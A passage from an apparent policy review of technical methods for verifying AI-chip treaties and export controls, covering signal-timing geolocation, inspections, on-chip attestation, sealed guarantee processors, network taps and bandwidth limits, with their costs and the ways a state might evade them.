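The result for Tokyo depends on the assumption that the signal traveled through fiber. If it traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the first circle would grow to about 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. That speed is the only limit that nobody can beat, but IAPS expects that chips in their declared locations would often fail a test based on it, perhaps more than half the time.

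The rest of the weakness comes from indirect internet routes. In one of IAPS's examples, data traveled 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are 7,500 km apart. A verifier has to allow for such delays or it will accuse honest owners. A cheater can avoid the delays by renting a direct private cable, then use the allowance to hide a chip farther away. According to *5G CATS* (2026), each millisecond of allowance adds about 100 km. IAPS puts the rent for one fiber at $100–1,500 per mile per month, which a state can easily afford.

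A cheater could also attack the landmarks. IAPS cites work in which control of a third of them shifted the apparent position by about 700 km. Alternatively, a cheater could extract the chip's secret key and have a computer in the right place answer for a chip somewhere else. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying a chip by the quirks of its hardware instead of a key. The method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

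*5G CATS* reduces the allowance by running the check over a low-delay mobile network service. In simulation, it caught every attempt to relay the signal over 300 km. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) compared delays measured on real networks with a machine's true location and with 11 false ones. The check accepted the true location and rejected nine of the false ones. This tested false claims but not tampering with the signals, which a determined state would also attempt.

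Signal timing suits export controls better than it suits a treaty. An export official mainly wants to know that a chip is not in a forbidden country, and a circle hundreds of kilometers wide can often establish that. But if China is a party to the agreement, its chips are allowed to be in China, and the verifier needs to know whether they are in the declared building or in a secret one across town. That requires a landmark in or next to each declared site. A round trip of 0.1 milliseconds over fiber would place a chip within 10 km of the landmark. The landmarks would be on the inspected state's territory, where they are easiest to attack.

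Petrie and colleagues show that a sealed device could also time the signals itself and report only that it is in a permitted area. This would help a state that is willing to keep its chips inside agreed zones but not to disclose exactly where they are.

Governments may soon get practical experience with these checks. US lawmakers are considering adding the Chip Security Act, which would require ways of detecting smuggled chips, to the annual defense bill. The chip industry's trade association called the act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but a congressman says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia is already developing timing software for its newer chips.

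### Inspecting the chips

The alternative to timing is to look at the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ways to check where chips are that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
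| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Recalling random chips | High | Relatively invasive |
| Timing signals | High | Not invasive |

The ratings are for catching smugglers, and Avellar and Grunewald consider a method useful if it makes evasion more expensive. A state could pay much more than a smuggler to cheat, so the "high" rating for timing signals is too generous for a treaty. Timing also works only once a chip is installed and online, so it misses diversions during shipping and storage.

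On-site inspection can fail too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they fooled inspectors with dummy servers carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors test whether the equipment works. The stronger check is to switch a chip on and have it prove its identity cryptographically.

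Video inspections are cheaper than site visits but easier to fake, since AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a server room. An auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unscripted, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Fixed cameras can be aimed at each other, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on another.

In a chip recall, the verifier names a few serial numbers, and the owner has to ship those chips to an embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. The burden is small, because data centers already replace about nine in every 2,000 such chips each year. For a treaty, however, a recall shows only that a state can deliver the chip within two days, which it could easily do from a secret site in the same country.

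Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill would accept "periodic" audits, which don't have to be random, and that an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. Between visits, Scher and Thiergart would have cameras watching the chips and guards at the exits, so that a chip can't leave unnoticed after the inspectors have counted it.

None of these methods shows what a chip is computing, so they would not detect a forbidden model being trained on chips that are all where the register says they are.

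### Gathering the chips or leaving them in place

The MIRI treaty is the strictest design because it would have states move some chips. They would have 120 days to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would count as a cluster. Large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, if inspectors can secure and monitor them. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

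The deadline looks optimistic even by Scher and colleagues' own estimates. Under their timetable, authorities would monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but would not register clusters as small as 16 until the second year.

If the treaty's technical body decides that the available methods can't rule out forbidden work on some hardware, the owner must switch that hardware off, and inspectors or another approved method must continuously confirm that it stays off. This works even if the other methods are immature, because a chip without power can't train anything. Koopmanschap and Barten note that gathering the chips together makes this easier, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

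Most of the other designs leave chips where they are and monitor them there. Plan A would instead move chips into licensed data centers. Scher and Thiergart recommend fewer sites to simplify the work, but don't require it. The two approaches are much alike for the largest data centers, since even the MIRI treaty lets those stay where they are. They differ over small clusters and over whether a chip may keep running while the verifier is unsure about it.

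Gathering the chips is the more certain method, and states could begin right away. Inspectors would have fewer buildings to guard and could rely on cameras, locks and direct inspection. Scher and colleagues doubt that the security features in today's chips would hold up against a state, and they cite an estimate that better ones would take two to five years to develop. Owners could also refuse a software update that reports a chip's location. Under every design, chips sold before the register began would still have to be found.

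These measures would be expensive, though. Governments might have to build new data center space before they could move any chips, and the US government would probably have to compensate owners if it took their property. Switching chips off could cost far more. Scher and Thiergart warn that by then AI systems may be producing great economic value or supporting critical services.

A government that fears attack could also be reluctant to sign because gathered chips are easier to watch and to destroy. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage because it discourages a state from breaking the agreement. The treaty would allow foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites, which might make it easier to accept but would give up some of the certainty that justifies moving the chips.

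Leaving chips in place would burden owners and governments less, so states could probably agree to it sooner. It seems the better choice for a rule that covers only very large training runs, since small clusters matter little under such a rule and the large sites wouldn't move anyway. The case for gathering chips is strongest under a low limit like MIRI's, which a few hundred chips in an office building could exceed within months. Even then, gathering them might be a temporary measure. Scher and colleagues accept that chips wouldn't have to be in declared facilities if secure monitoring hardware existed, and they think states could fit it to existing chips in one to two years, provided they had already located the chips.

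## Evidence from hardware built into or sealed around the chip

Once a verifier knows where a chip is, it still has to find out what the chip has been computing. Several designs get evidence of this from features inside the AI chip or from a second processor sealed in with it.

### Weight snapshots

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights among many chips. Every training step changes the weights slightly. The numbers in a chip's memory therefore depend on the whole history of the run, and a run with other data or settings has practically no chance of producing the same ones. Shavit uses them as a fingerprint:

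1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the basic software that operates the hardware) pauses the job and copies the weights from memory into the prover's storage. If the prover knew the schedule, it could load harmless weights just beforehand.
2. The firmware computes a *hash* of the copy, a short number that would come out differently if anyone altered the copy. It stores the hash on the chip, where the prover can't overwrite it.
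3. The prover keeps a record of every training run: the settings, the data in the order used, and full copies of the weights from along the way. It gives the verifier only hashes of this record. Such a hash is a *commitment*, because any later change to the record would show.
4. The verifier picks chips at random from a list of all the prover's chips. Inspectors visit them or have them sent to a neutral site, with the data storage removed. They check the serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
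5. The prover has to explain each hash with a training record. The two sides re-run parts of the record on computers they both trust, and then check whether the run broke a rule.

The verifier never sees the weights or the data. If the prover can't or won't explain a hash, Shavit treats that as a sign of guilt, as an auditor would.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a share *f* of the prover's chips took part in a forbidden run, and inspectors examine *n* chips at random. The chance that they find at least one offending chip is:

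detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If one chip in a thousand took part (f = 0.1%) and inspectors examine 3,000, the probability that they examine at least one that took part is about 95%, as in the search for diverted chips. The total number of chips affects this probability only through *f*. A run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so inspectors have to examine more chips as the stock grows to keep the same probability.

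The formula assumes that every offending chip holds an incriminating snapshot. In Shavit's example, a chip takes a snapshot about every ten days and has a 95% chance of holding at least one after 30 days, so inspectors need to inspect about 5% more chips. Snapshots from early in a run aren't incriminating, because the prover could have stopped before the limit. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs that reach twice the limit. A verifier who also wants to catch runs between the limit and twice the limit can set the stated limit at half the actual one.

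A cheater who uses fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because each chip goes through more rounds of inspection. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance. Splitting the training run among several companies would help the cheater more if the verifier sampled each company separately, so Shavit suggests treating all the world's chips as one pool.

A 90% chance of catching any run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If an inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that means 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. With the same stock, the MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would require ten times as many inspectors, so the method is much better suited to high limits.

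### What the protocol takes for granted

Shavit's protocol assumes that dangerous models will keep needing large training runs on data center chips, and that the list of chips is complete. It also assumes that tampering will leave visible damage, and that the chipmaker won't secretly help the prover by approving firmware that skips the logging. Finally, it requires that nobody can invent a false training record that matches the logged weights. Shavit left this last problem open because other researchers had already fooled the known methods for checking such records.

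A more basic gap is that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way to use firmware to distinguish that work from training. Until there is one, some chips have to be exempt, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the prover allows the verifier to monitor. This is a serious weakness between rivals, because the exempt chips are the obvious ones to cheat with.

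The protocol is also designed for a prover that will break the rules only if it can still appear innocent, so it would do little to deter a state willing to be caught a month after finishing the model.

### Secure boot, attestation and confidential computing

A log is useful only if the chip runs the logging firmware. Many chips already have security features that could help with this, though manufacturers added them for commercial reasons.

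With *secure boot*, a chip checks the digital signature on its firmware at startup and runs the firmware only if an approved party, normally the manufacturer, has signed it. A version check can also stop the owner from going back to older firmware that didn't log anything. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common physical attack, in which the attacker disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check so that an unprotected chip accepts unapproved firmware.

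*Attestation* lets someone far away confirm what a device is running. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how it works on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100:

1. As the chip starts, it measures its own state and derives a new key from the measurements. A permanent key inside the chip signs the new one.
2. The chip produces a report on its state. The report includes a number that is used only once, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
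3. The chip signs the report with the new key.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and learns that this is a genuine Nvidia chip running in its secure mode.

All of this depends on Nvidia and on the permanent key staying secret. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, chipmakers don't design current chips to stop a well-funded attacker from extracting that key.

*Confidential computing* encrypts a job's data so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Cloud customers use it to protect their data from the cloud provider. It could also provide the trusted machine in which a prover and a verifier combine their secret data. Each would send encrypted data that only the agreed program can decrypt, and both would receive a signed result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in confidential safety tests with the AI developer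 Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs that use several GPUs. It now does, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between the GPUs in a system, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A frontier training run still needs many such systems working together.

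### Workload certificates

Attestation identifies the software a chip started with, but not which model the chip then trained or on what data. In Baker and colleagues' on-chip layer, the chip's system software provides that information by signing a certificate for each job, and secure boot ensures that the chip runs this software. One certificate might confirm that a model was trained using certain code and data, and another that a certain model generated a piece of text.

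The prover first declares whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software then compares these declarations with what the code does. During training, for example, chips constantly combine their updates to the weights, so data that never takes part in this exchange probably isn't the weights. The software then runs the tests the rule requires, or signs a log so that the verifier can run them later under confidential computing.

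A prover might delete a certificate to hide a job. To prevent this, the chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that only the system software can change. Each certificate could also record how many chip-hours the job took, so a missing certificate would leave chip-hours unaccounted for. A prover might also mix unmodified chips with ones altered to log nothing. To counter this, Baker and colleagues propose that the chips in a cluster check each other's credentials before working together.

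If all this worked, it would meet subgoals 1.A, 1.B and 2.A with little guesswork, because the evidence comes from inside the chip. The hard part is checking the labels, since a prover could disguise forbidden weights as ordinary output, or generate training data inside the cluster so that it never appears as an input. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Simpler efforts already exist. Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that use existing security features to document how someone trained a model.

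### A second processor in a sealed case

A workload certificate comes from the same chip that does the work, so the manufacturer may have to slow down, redesign or delay its main product to make the certificate more secure. The FlexHEG avoids this by leaving the checking to its second processor, the "guarantee processor". Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, chose a separate chip partly because outsiders can audit it more easily than a block inside a secret commercial design. The guarantee processor's design would be open source, and it could work with several makes of AI chip.

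Guarantee processors track computation by passing signed "receipts" to each other. Suppose three devices contribute 2×10^23, 3×10^23 and 4×10^23 FLOP to a model. Their processors add these up to 9×10^23, but report to the verifier only that the model took less than 10^24 FLOP. A receipt can also carry hashes of the training data, or show which model produced an answer. The receipts wouldn't count computation done elsewhere if its results were brought in as "training data", a loophole that Aguirre's way of counting is meant to close. Petrie and colleagues think this problem is probably solvable.

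The case has to stop the prover from interfering with either chip. One method is to run a fine wire mesh through the walls and monitor its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. If the sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it. IBM and Private Machines already sell cases with the highest US government rating for small security processors. AI chips produce much more heat than these processors. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows whether a determined state can open even the best cases.

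The required strength of the case depends on the promise being verified. Petrie and Aarne point out that a *tamper-evident* case, which only shows damage afterwards, is enough to verify what a chip did in the past. Inspectors can look at a random sample, as in Shavit's protocol. A promise about the future needs a *tamper-responsive* case that disables the chip, since otherwise the state could break the case open and keep using the chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 hardware mechanisms, Ansari (2026) argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for a treaty, as it is for the IAEA.

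The researcher David Dalrymple's original idea was more ambitious: chips would enforce agreed rules so reliably that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues gave up on that for early versions because they doubted that anyone should trust new hardware so much, and because some rules depend on facts that a chip can't observe. For example, a chip can't detect whether someone using it to search software for security holes plans to fix them or exploit them.

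### What each kind of hardware can verify

Ansari also covers simpler devices that only measure computation. One proposal is to scatter about 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block would count down an allowance of authorized work, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. A cheaper option is to use the performance counters already in H100s, but engineers built those for debugging, and Ansari considers them the easiest to manipulate.

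| Hardware | Compute totals | Workloads | Model identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation alone | No | Only the software a chip started with | No |
| On-chip meters | Yes, for each chip | No | No |
| Shavit's snapshots | Yes, for each training run | Training only | The model in training, once the prover has explained the snapshot |
| Baker and colleagues' certificates | Yes, if certificates state chip-hours | Training and inference | Yes |
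| FlexHEG receipts | Yes, added up across chips | Training, inference and some other work | Yes |

The entries in the table hold only if the hardware works as intended. The designs in the last two rows are meant to do the most but also need the most new software, so a state that only wants to cap training compute might do better with a good compute meter.

### Getting hardware that a rival can check

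Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips would withstand an attack by a state. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that held a high official certification. Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related features had 55 known flaws in 2024 alone. Some products have become more secure, however. Breaking an iPhone's secure boot was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is years out of date.

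In an agreement between rivals, the verifier may distrust the chip's designer and manufacturer as well as its owner, a problem that companies rarely face. The designer could build in a secret weakness or sign vulnerable firmware. Baker and colleagues propose that the designer disclose the relevant parts of the design to the verifier. The parties could also revoke the designer's signing key, so that the designer could no longer approve firmware alone, and jointly determine what an uncompromised chip should report when it starts.

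The verifier must then confirm that the finished chip matches the published design. Engineers can do this by stripping the chip layer by layer and photographing each layer with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so the work is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest examining only the security component and using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, so that many microscopes can work at once. Even if the chip matches perfectly, the verifier must still search the design for hidden flaws, which is a strong reason to keep the security processor small and simple. It remains disputed whether these checks could ever satisfy a rival.

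When the guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip, a state could divert chips before anyone seals them into cases. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues propose pairing each AI chip cryptographically with one guarantee processor, so that the chip won't run without that processor.

Chips already in use are the largest practical obstacle. Owners can patch some firmware faults but usually not hardware faults. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Waiting for owners to upgrade is cheaper but slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would displace older ones from frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer started work.

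Petrie and Aarne therefore look for ways to adapt existing chips. A guarantee processor could go into a spare slot in the server, or replace the card that connects the server to the network, which would make it a kind of network tap. New firmware would be faster still, but it relies on the chip's existing security, and the manufacturer would have to sign it. Early versions might use ordinary locks, seals and cameras instead of a special case. These shortcuts give weaker evidence, but they are the only designs in this group that would help with chips already in data centers.

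### Hardware that can also block work

Some of this hardware could stop a forbidden job as well as report it. In a scheme called offline licensing, a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed license. The verifier would issue licenses only for chips with valid certificates, so a hidden cluster would soon become useless. This is the only on-chip mechanism that directly addresses subgoal 2.B, but it would not affect older chips built without it.

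Baker and colleagues worry about the power such a lock gives its holder. They describe a milder version in which the prover's own chips issue the licenses. The verifier would see every license, including any for an undeclared cluster, but couldn't refuse one. The prover could keep spare license-issuing chips in secure places in case someone sabotaged the main ones.

The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues proposes that changing a FlexHEG's rules would require signatures from a set number of the parties, such as four out of five. A chip would have to install a signed update about every three months or stop working. If four of five states must sign, any two of them can block a new rule, but by refusing every update they could also shut down everyone's chips, including their own. To prevent such a shutdown, the report proposes letting a chip return at any time to a basic set of rules that limits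 only the size of the cluster it works in. An owner who fell back on these rules could keep running small jobs but not frontier training.

The 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues adds that the self-destruct mechanism should be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set it off remotely. They also wanted to limit what future updates can contain, for instance by ruling out secret surveillance, but concluded that this is probably impossible at first, because someone would have to define a "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to detect one. Protection against such updates therefore depends mainly on which states hold the signing keys and whether they would collude.

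States could avoid most of these risks by using FlexHEGs only for verification, with no forced updates and no power to block. No state would then gain a new way to coerce another. But a FlexHEG in a hidden data center would keep working normally, and the verifier would learn nothing from it unless the chip's owner handed over the receipts.

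## Recording the traffic between chips

A verifier who doesn't trust a chip's security features can still learn a lot by recording the data that passes through its cables. Large AI jobs run on many chips that constantly exchange data, and the amount and content of that data depend on the job.

### What the cables carry

Developers usually train several copies of a model at once, each on its own group of chips and its own share of the data. After every step, the groups exchange *gradients*, the corrections each has computed for the weights, so that the copies stay identical. A company that serves users also runs many copies, but each one answers requests on its own and has nothing to exchange with the others.

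*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how traffic differs between training and serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. In training, each group of chips has to send and receive about 1.3 terabytes of gradients at every step. If a step lasts ten seconds, the traffic is on the order of 10^11 bytes per second. A rack of 72 chips serving the same model might produce 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second per chip. At two bytes per token, the rack needs only about 10^6 bytes per second.

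Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, divides a data center's cables into three networks:

- **The front-end network** leads to the outside world. It carries users' requests, the model's answers and engineers' commands.
- **The storage network** carries training data and weights to the chips, and saved copies of the weights back to the disks.
- **The compute network** carries gradients and other intermediate results between chips.

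The front-end network carries the least data and is the easiest to interpret. The compute network carries by far the most, and a verifier can learn little from its raw numbers without matching them to a declared job. Some data centers merge two of the networks, so a verifier has to trace the cables before deciding where to put its devices.

### Comparing traffic with the declaration

In Baker and colleagues' tap layer, devices inspected by both sides copy the data passing between chips, including the code the chips are told to run. A small computer cluster that both sides have secured then compares the copies with the declared workload. Gradients that the declared training run could not have produced would be a sign of another job. The comparison is meant to confirm that the monitored chips did the declared work and no other, which covers subgoals 1.A and 2.A.

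Much of this has not been built. Nobody yet has a method for reliably confirming from a cluster's traffic that the cluster ran only the claimed workload. Engineers also have to design suitable taps or find existing ones, and build the small shared clusters. Baker and colleagues count the FlexHEG, with its second processor, as a version of this layer.

### Cankaya's capture system

Cankaya makes the tap as simple as possible and leaves all analysis to other machines. The design draws a perimeter around a group of servers, so that data can get in or out only over a tapped cable. It handles a user's request like this:

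1. The request enters over the cable and the answer leaves the same way, mixed with engineers' logins, file transfers and other customers' data.
2. The tap copies everything and computes a hash of each batch of data packets. Its circuits are fixed and it never interprets the contents, which leaves an attacker very little to work with.
3. The hashes leave the building, and both sides store them. The tap adds no time stamps, because the last digits of a time stamp could hide a message. Each side notes for itself when a hash arrives.
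4. The prover computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic. If they match, the tap has sent nothing except the agreed hashes.
5. The prover keeps the traffic, or whatever it needs to regenerate it exactly. It also writes a manifest describing what the hashes stand for, such as the answer to a particular request.

The verifier can later pick any hashes and demand the data they were computed from, which the prover feeds into an isolated checking machine inside the prover's facility. A prover that can't produce matching data fails the check. The verifier doesn't need to trust the manifest, because the checking machine can compare it with the traffic. The manifest mainly helps the verifier ask for whole files or answers, since the tap cuts the stream into batches regardless of where files begin or end.

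Exact regeneration is hard because changing a single bit changes the hash. Data packets carry headers, which work like address labels, and data centers don't normally keep them for long. The prover could start storing them, which Cankaya estimates would roughly triple the storage needed. Alternatively, the tap could hash only the packets' contents, but then the headers could carry hidden messages.

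### Watching the other side's device

The tap belongs to the verifier but handles the prover's secrets, so the prover has to be sure that it doesn't leak them. Cankaya uses optical splitters for this. The simplest kind is a pair of fibers whose glass cores are fused together so that light from one passes into both. A splitter contains no electronics, and an inspector can check it with a microscope. A splitter on the tap's output gives the prover an exact copy of what the verifier receives.

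A malicious tap might still send the right hashes while hiding a message in the timing or color of the light, so the prover can pass the output through its own relay. The relay converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then sends it on in batches or at random times. Another splitter returns the relay's output to the tap for comparison, so that the verifier can check that the relay isn't altering the hashes.

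The verifier sends demands to the checking machine over a one-way link, which has a laser only at the sending end and a receiver only at the other. The prover can watch the link through splitters to confirm that nothing travels back to the verifier. With this design, the two sides don't have to agree on a digital chip that both trust.

A cheating prover could also hide messages in the servers' own traffic, such as in packet headers or the gaps between packets. An *active warden* removes such messages by rewriting headers and evening out the timing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) combines a warden and taps in a "Secure Gateway Device", intended to check that a known data center did no other large job (subgoal 2.A). The most advanced warden that Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed network switch. A treaty would probably need one with fixed circuits, which nobody has made.

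Cankaya suggests memory challenges as an optional second source of evidence. The verifier asks a server for a random piece of the data it is supposed to hold and times the reply. A server can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. In principle, a slow reply would show that the data was somewhere else, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that this works between servers in a data center.

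### Small groups for serving, large ones for training

A perimeter around a few hundred chips is enough to monitor serving. Cankaya estimates the output traffic of a standard unit of 256 H100-class chips, using throughput figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The unit produces about 385,000 tokens per second, and in a common format each token travels in a package of about 250 bytes. The total is 96 megabytes (0.77 gigabits) per second, which an ordinary network card can handle. The heavy traffic between the chips stays inside the perimeter, so the verifier doesn't have to record it.

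This arrangement does not work for training because each unit has to exchange gradients with tens or hundreds of others. In Cankaya's example, the links a unit would use for this can carry 204.8 terabits per second, more than 250,000 times the front-end traffic. The verifier could draw the perimeter around the entire training cluster, so that gradients never cross it. That keeps the taps cheap but makes the record coarser, because it captures only what enters and leaves the cluster.

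The alternative is to tap the fast links and record a sample. Every link between units would have a splitter, and an optical switch would connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a hashing device. Recording one part in 10,000 of the traffic would still mean handling about 20 gigabits per second. A small sample can be enough because a gradient depends on the weights and the training data in that step, which makes it practically unique. The verifier can have the step re-run and compare the result with the sample. By the same arithmetic as for inspecting chips, 300 samples would have about a 95% chance of catching a hidden job that produced 1% of the traffic, if the comparison is reliable.

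Groups of tightly connected chips are also growing. Google connects more than 9,000 of its own AI chips in a single pod, and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod, where taps between pods would not record it.

### Limiting the bandwidth instead

Scher and Thiergart outline a cheaper option, which is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Each group can still serve a model, but the groups can't exchange gradients fast enough to train a large one together. At one megabyte per second, exchanging DeepSeek-R1's gradients once would take about two weeks instead of ten seconds.

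Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this out on two servers, each with two of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Software on the servers reported the traffic between them every 15 seconds.

| Job | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes per second on average |
| Low-communication training (DiLoCo) | Almost none, with bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second |
| Answering text requests | About 10 kilobytes per second |
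| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes per second |

An alert threshold of one megabyte per second separated training from serving in all of these cases. The one false alarm came when a server loaded a model before serving it. A treaty could make an exception for rare bursts, or require a server trusted by the verifier to check the weights before they are loaded.

DiLoCo is the most important test here because it was designed for slow connections. The two servers each trained alone for 500 steps between exchanges of updates, which cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The alert caught it because the updates came in bursts, but a cheater could try to send them slowly instead. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report no DiLoCo run under an enforced limit, but their figures allow a rough estimate. At one megabyte per second, 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours to send.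 Without the limit, the ordinary run would have moved its 10 terabytes in about an hour and a half. The limit would therefore slow DiLoCo by a factor of about 20 and ordinary training by a factor of about 2,000. Methods that exchange less data than DiLoCo would be slowed less.

The right limit also depends on how companies format their answers. Cankaya's unit of 256 chips sends 96 megabytes per second, nearly a hundred times the limit in this test. At two bytes per token, it would send about 0.77 megabytes per second, just under the limit. A company that didn't want to reduce its traffic this way would ask for a higher limit, which would also leave more room for hidden training.

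### Taps and limits compared

| | Network taps | Bandwidth limits |
|---|---|---|
| What they can prove | Which model ran, on what input and with what output, once the recorded data has passed a check | That separate groups of chips did not train a large model together by ordinary methods |
| What the verifier learns | Hashes and the results of checks | The amount and timing of traffic |
| What the prover has to risk | Putting samples of its secret data into a checking machine | Very little |
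| What would weaken them | Encrypted links, copper cables, and signals that bypass the tap | Low-communication training, larger groups of chips, and training that consists mostly of inference |

The last weakness of bandwidth limits may be the most serious, which is that they may not stop training methods that send little data between chips. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so most of the work looks like serving. Another method, LoRA, trains only a small fraction of the weights, so it sends much less data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither method. Their limit also can't distinguish an approved model from a banned one, or stop a training run small enough to fit inside a single group of chips.

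Taps don't have these blind spots, since they record the contents of the traffic. Confidential computing helps with on-chip verification, but it can make a tap's recordings unreadable. If a chip encrypts its links and keeps the keys from the data center's operator, even the prover can't decode what the tap records. Most AI chips other than Nvidia's currently leave those links unencrypted, according to Cankaya, so this is mainly a problem for future hardware.

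A prover might also send signals around the tap, such as by radio or through the power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections, with parts costing less than 1% of the price of the monitored cluster. Cankaya would accept leaks below kilobits per second, because stopping them completely is much harder. At one kilobit per second, copying out a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years, but the same leak could carry about 20 words of plain text per second. It would therefore be of little use for smuggling out a secretly trained model but quite useful for getting secret answers from an approved one, which Cankaya considers the hardest violation to catch.

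For a temporary halt to large training runs, bandwidth limits look like the better first step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install simple software versions within a couple of person-weeks, and the prover reveals almost nothing. Verifying rules about which models may run, or what they may do, requires taps. Bandwidth limits and taps also work well together in a data center that only serves users. If a limit keeps gradients off the fast links, the verifier can concentrate on the front-end network, where taps are cheapest.

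### Costs and engineering problems

Cankaya estimates that front-end taps for a data center with 200,000 GPUs would require about $885,000 in parts, allowing for 100 times as much traffic as the model's answers alone would produce. That is about 0.01% of the cost of xAI's Colossus 1, which was about $9.3 billion. Taps on the storage network would cost 0.3–0.5% as much as the data center, and sampling the optical parts of the compute network would cost 0.2–1.5% as much. These figures are based on list prices and assumptions about traffic. The front-end estimate depends heavily on the mix of traffic at the data center's edge, which Cankaya considers an open question.

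Front-end taps are a mature technology. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic because regulators require records that would hold up in a dispute. Traders may try to hide what they are doing, but they have fewer resources than a state to attack the equipment.

Tapping the fast links is harder because a splitter takes light from a connection that has little to spare. A splitter that diverts 5–10% of the light should work on the type of fiber that usually runs between units. On the cheaper type often found inside them, only a 5% splitter would work, and only with direct cabling. The measured strength of the light in Meta's data centers already varies a good deal from link to link. Cankaya concludes that even a 10% splitter would measurably increase failures across a large fleet. The newest links run at twice the speed, and the diverted light would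 probably need amplifying before a device could read it.

Copper cables are harder to tap than optical fiber because an electrical signal can't be split the way light can. A tap has to receive the signal and send it out again. Existing devices that do this each add about 60 nanoseconds, a noticeable delay between chips that work in lockstep. The alternative is to modify the network switches to copy the traffic, which only their manufacturer can do. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year to reach production. Nvidia already connects 72 chips by copper within one rack and plans larger groups, so the part of the compute network that optical taps can't reach is growing.

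### Prototypes in 2026

The hardware firm Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines taps with re-running the recorded work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The article gives no measured speeds or error rates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo has also built a prototype bandwidth limiter that runs on a programmable network card. Their own limiter runs as software on the prover's machines, and they call it trivially easy to fake. Moving the limit onto separate hardware addresses that weakness.

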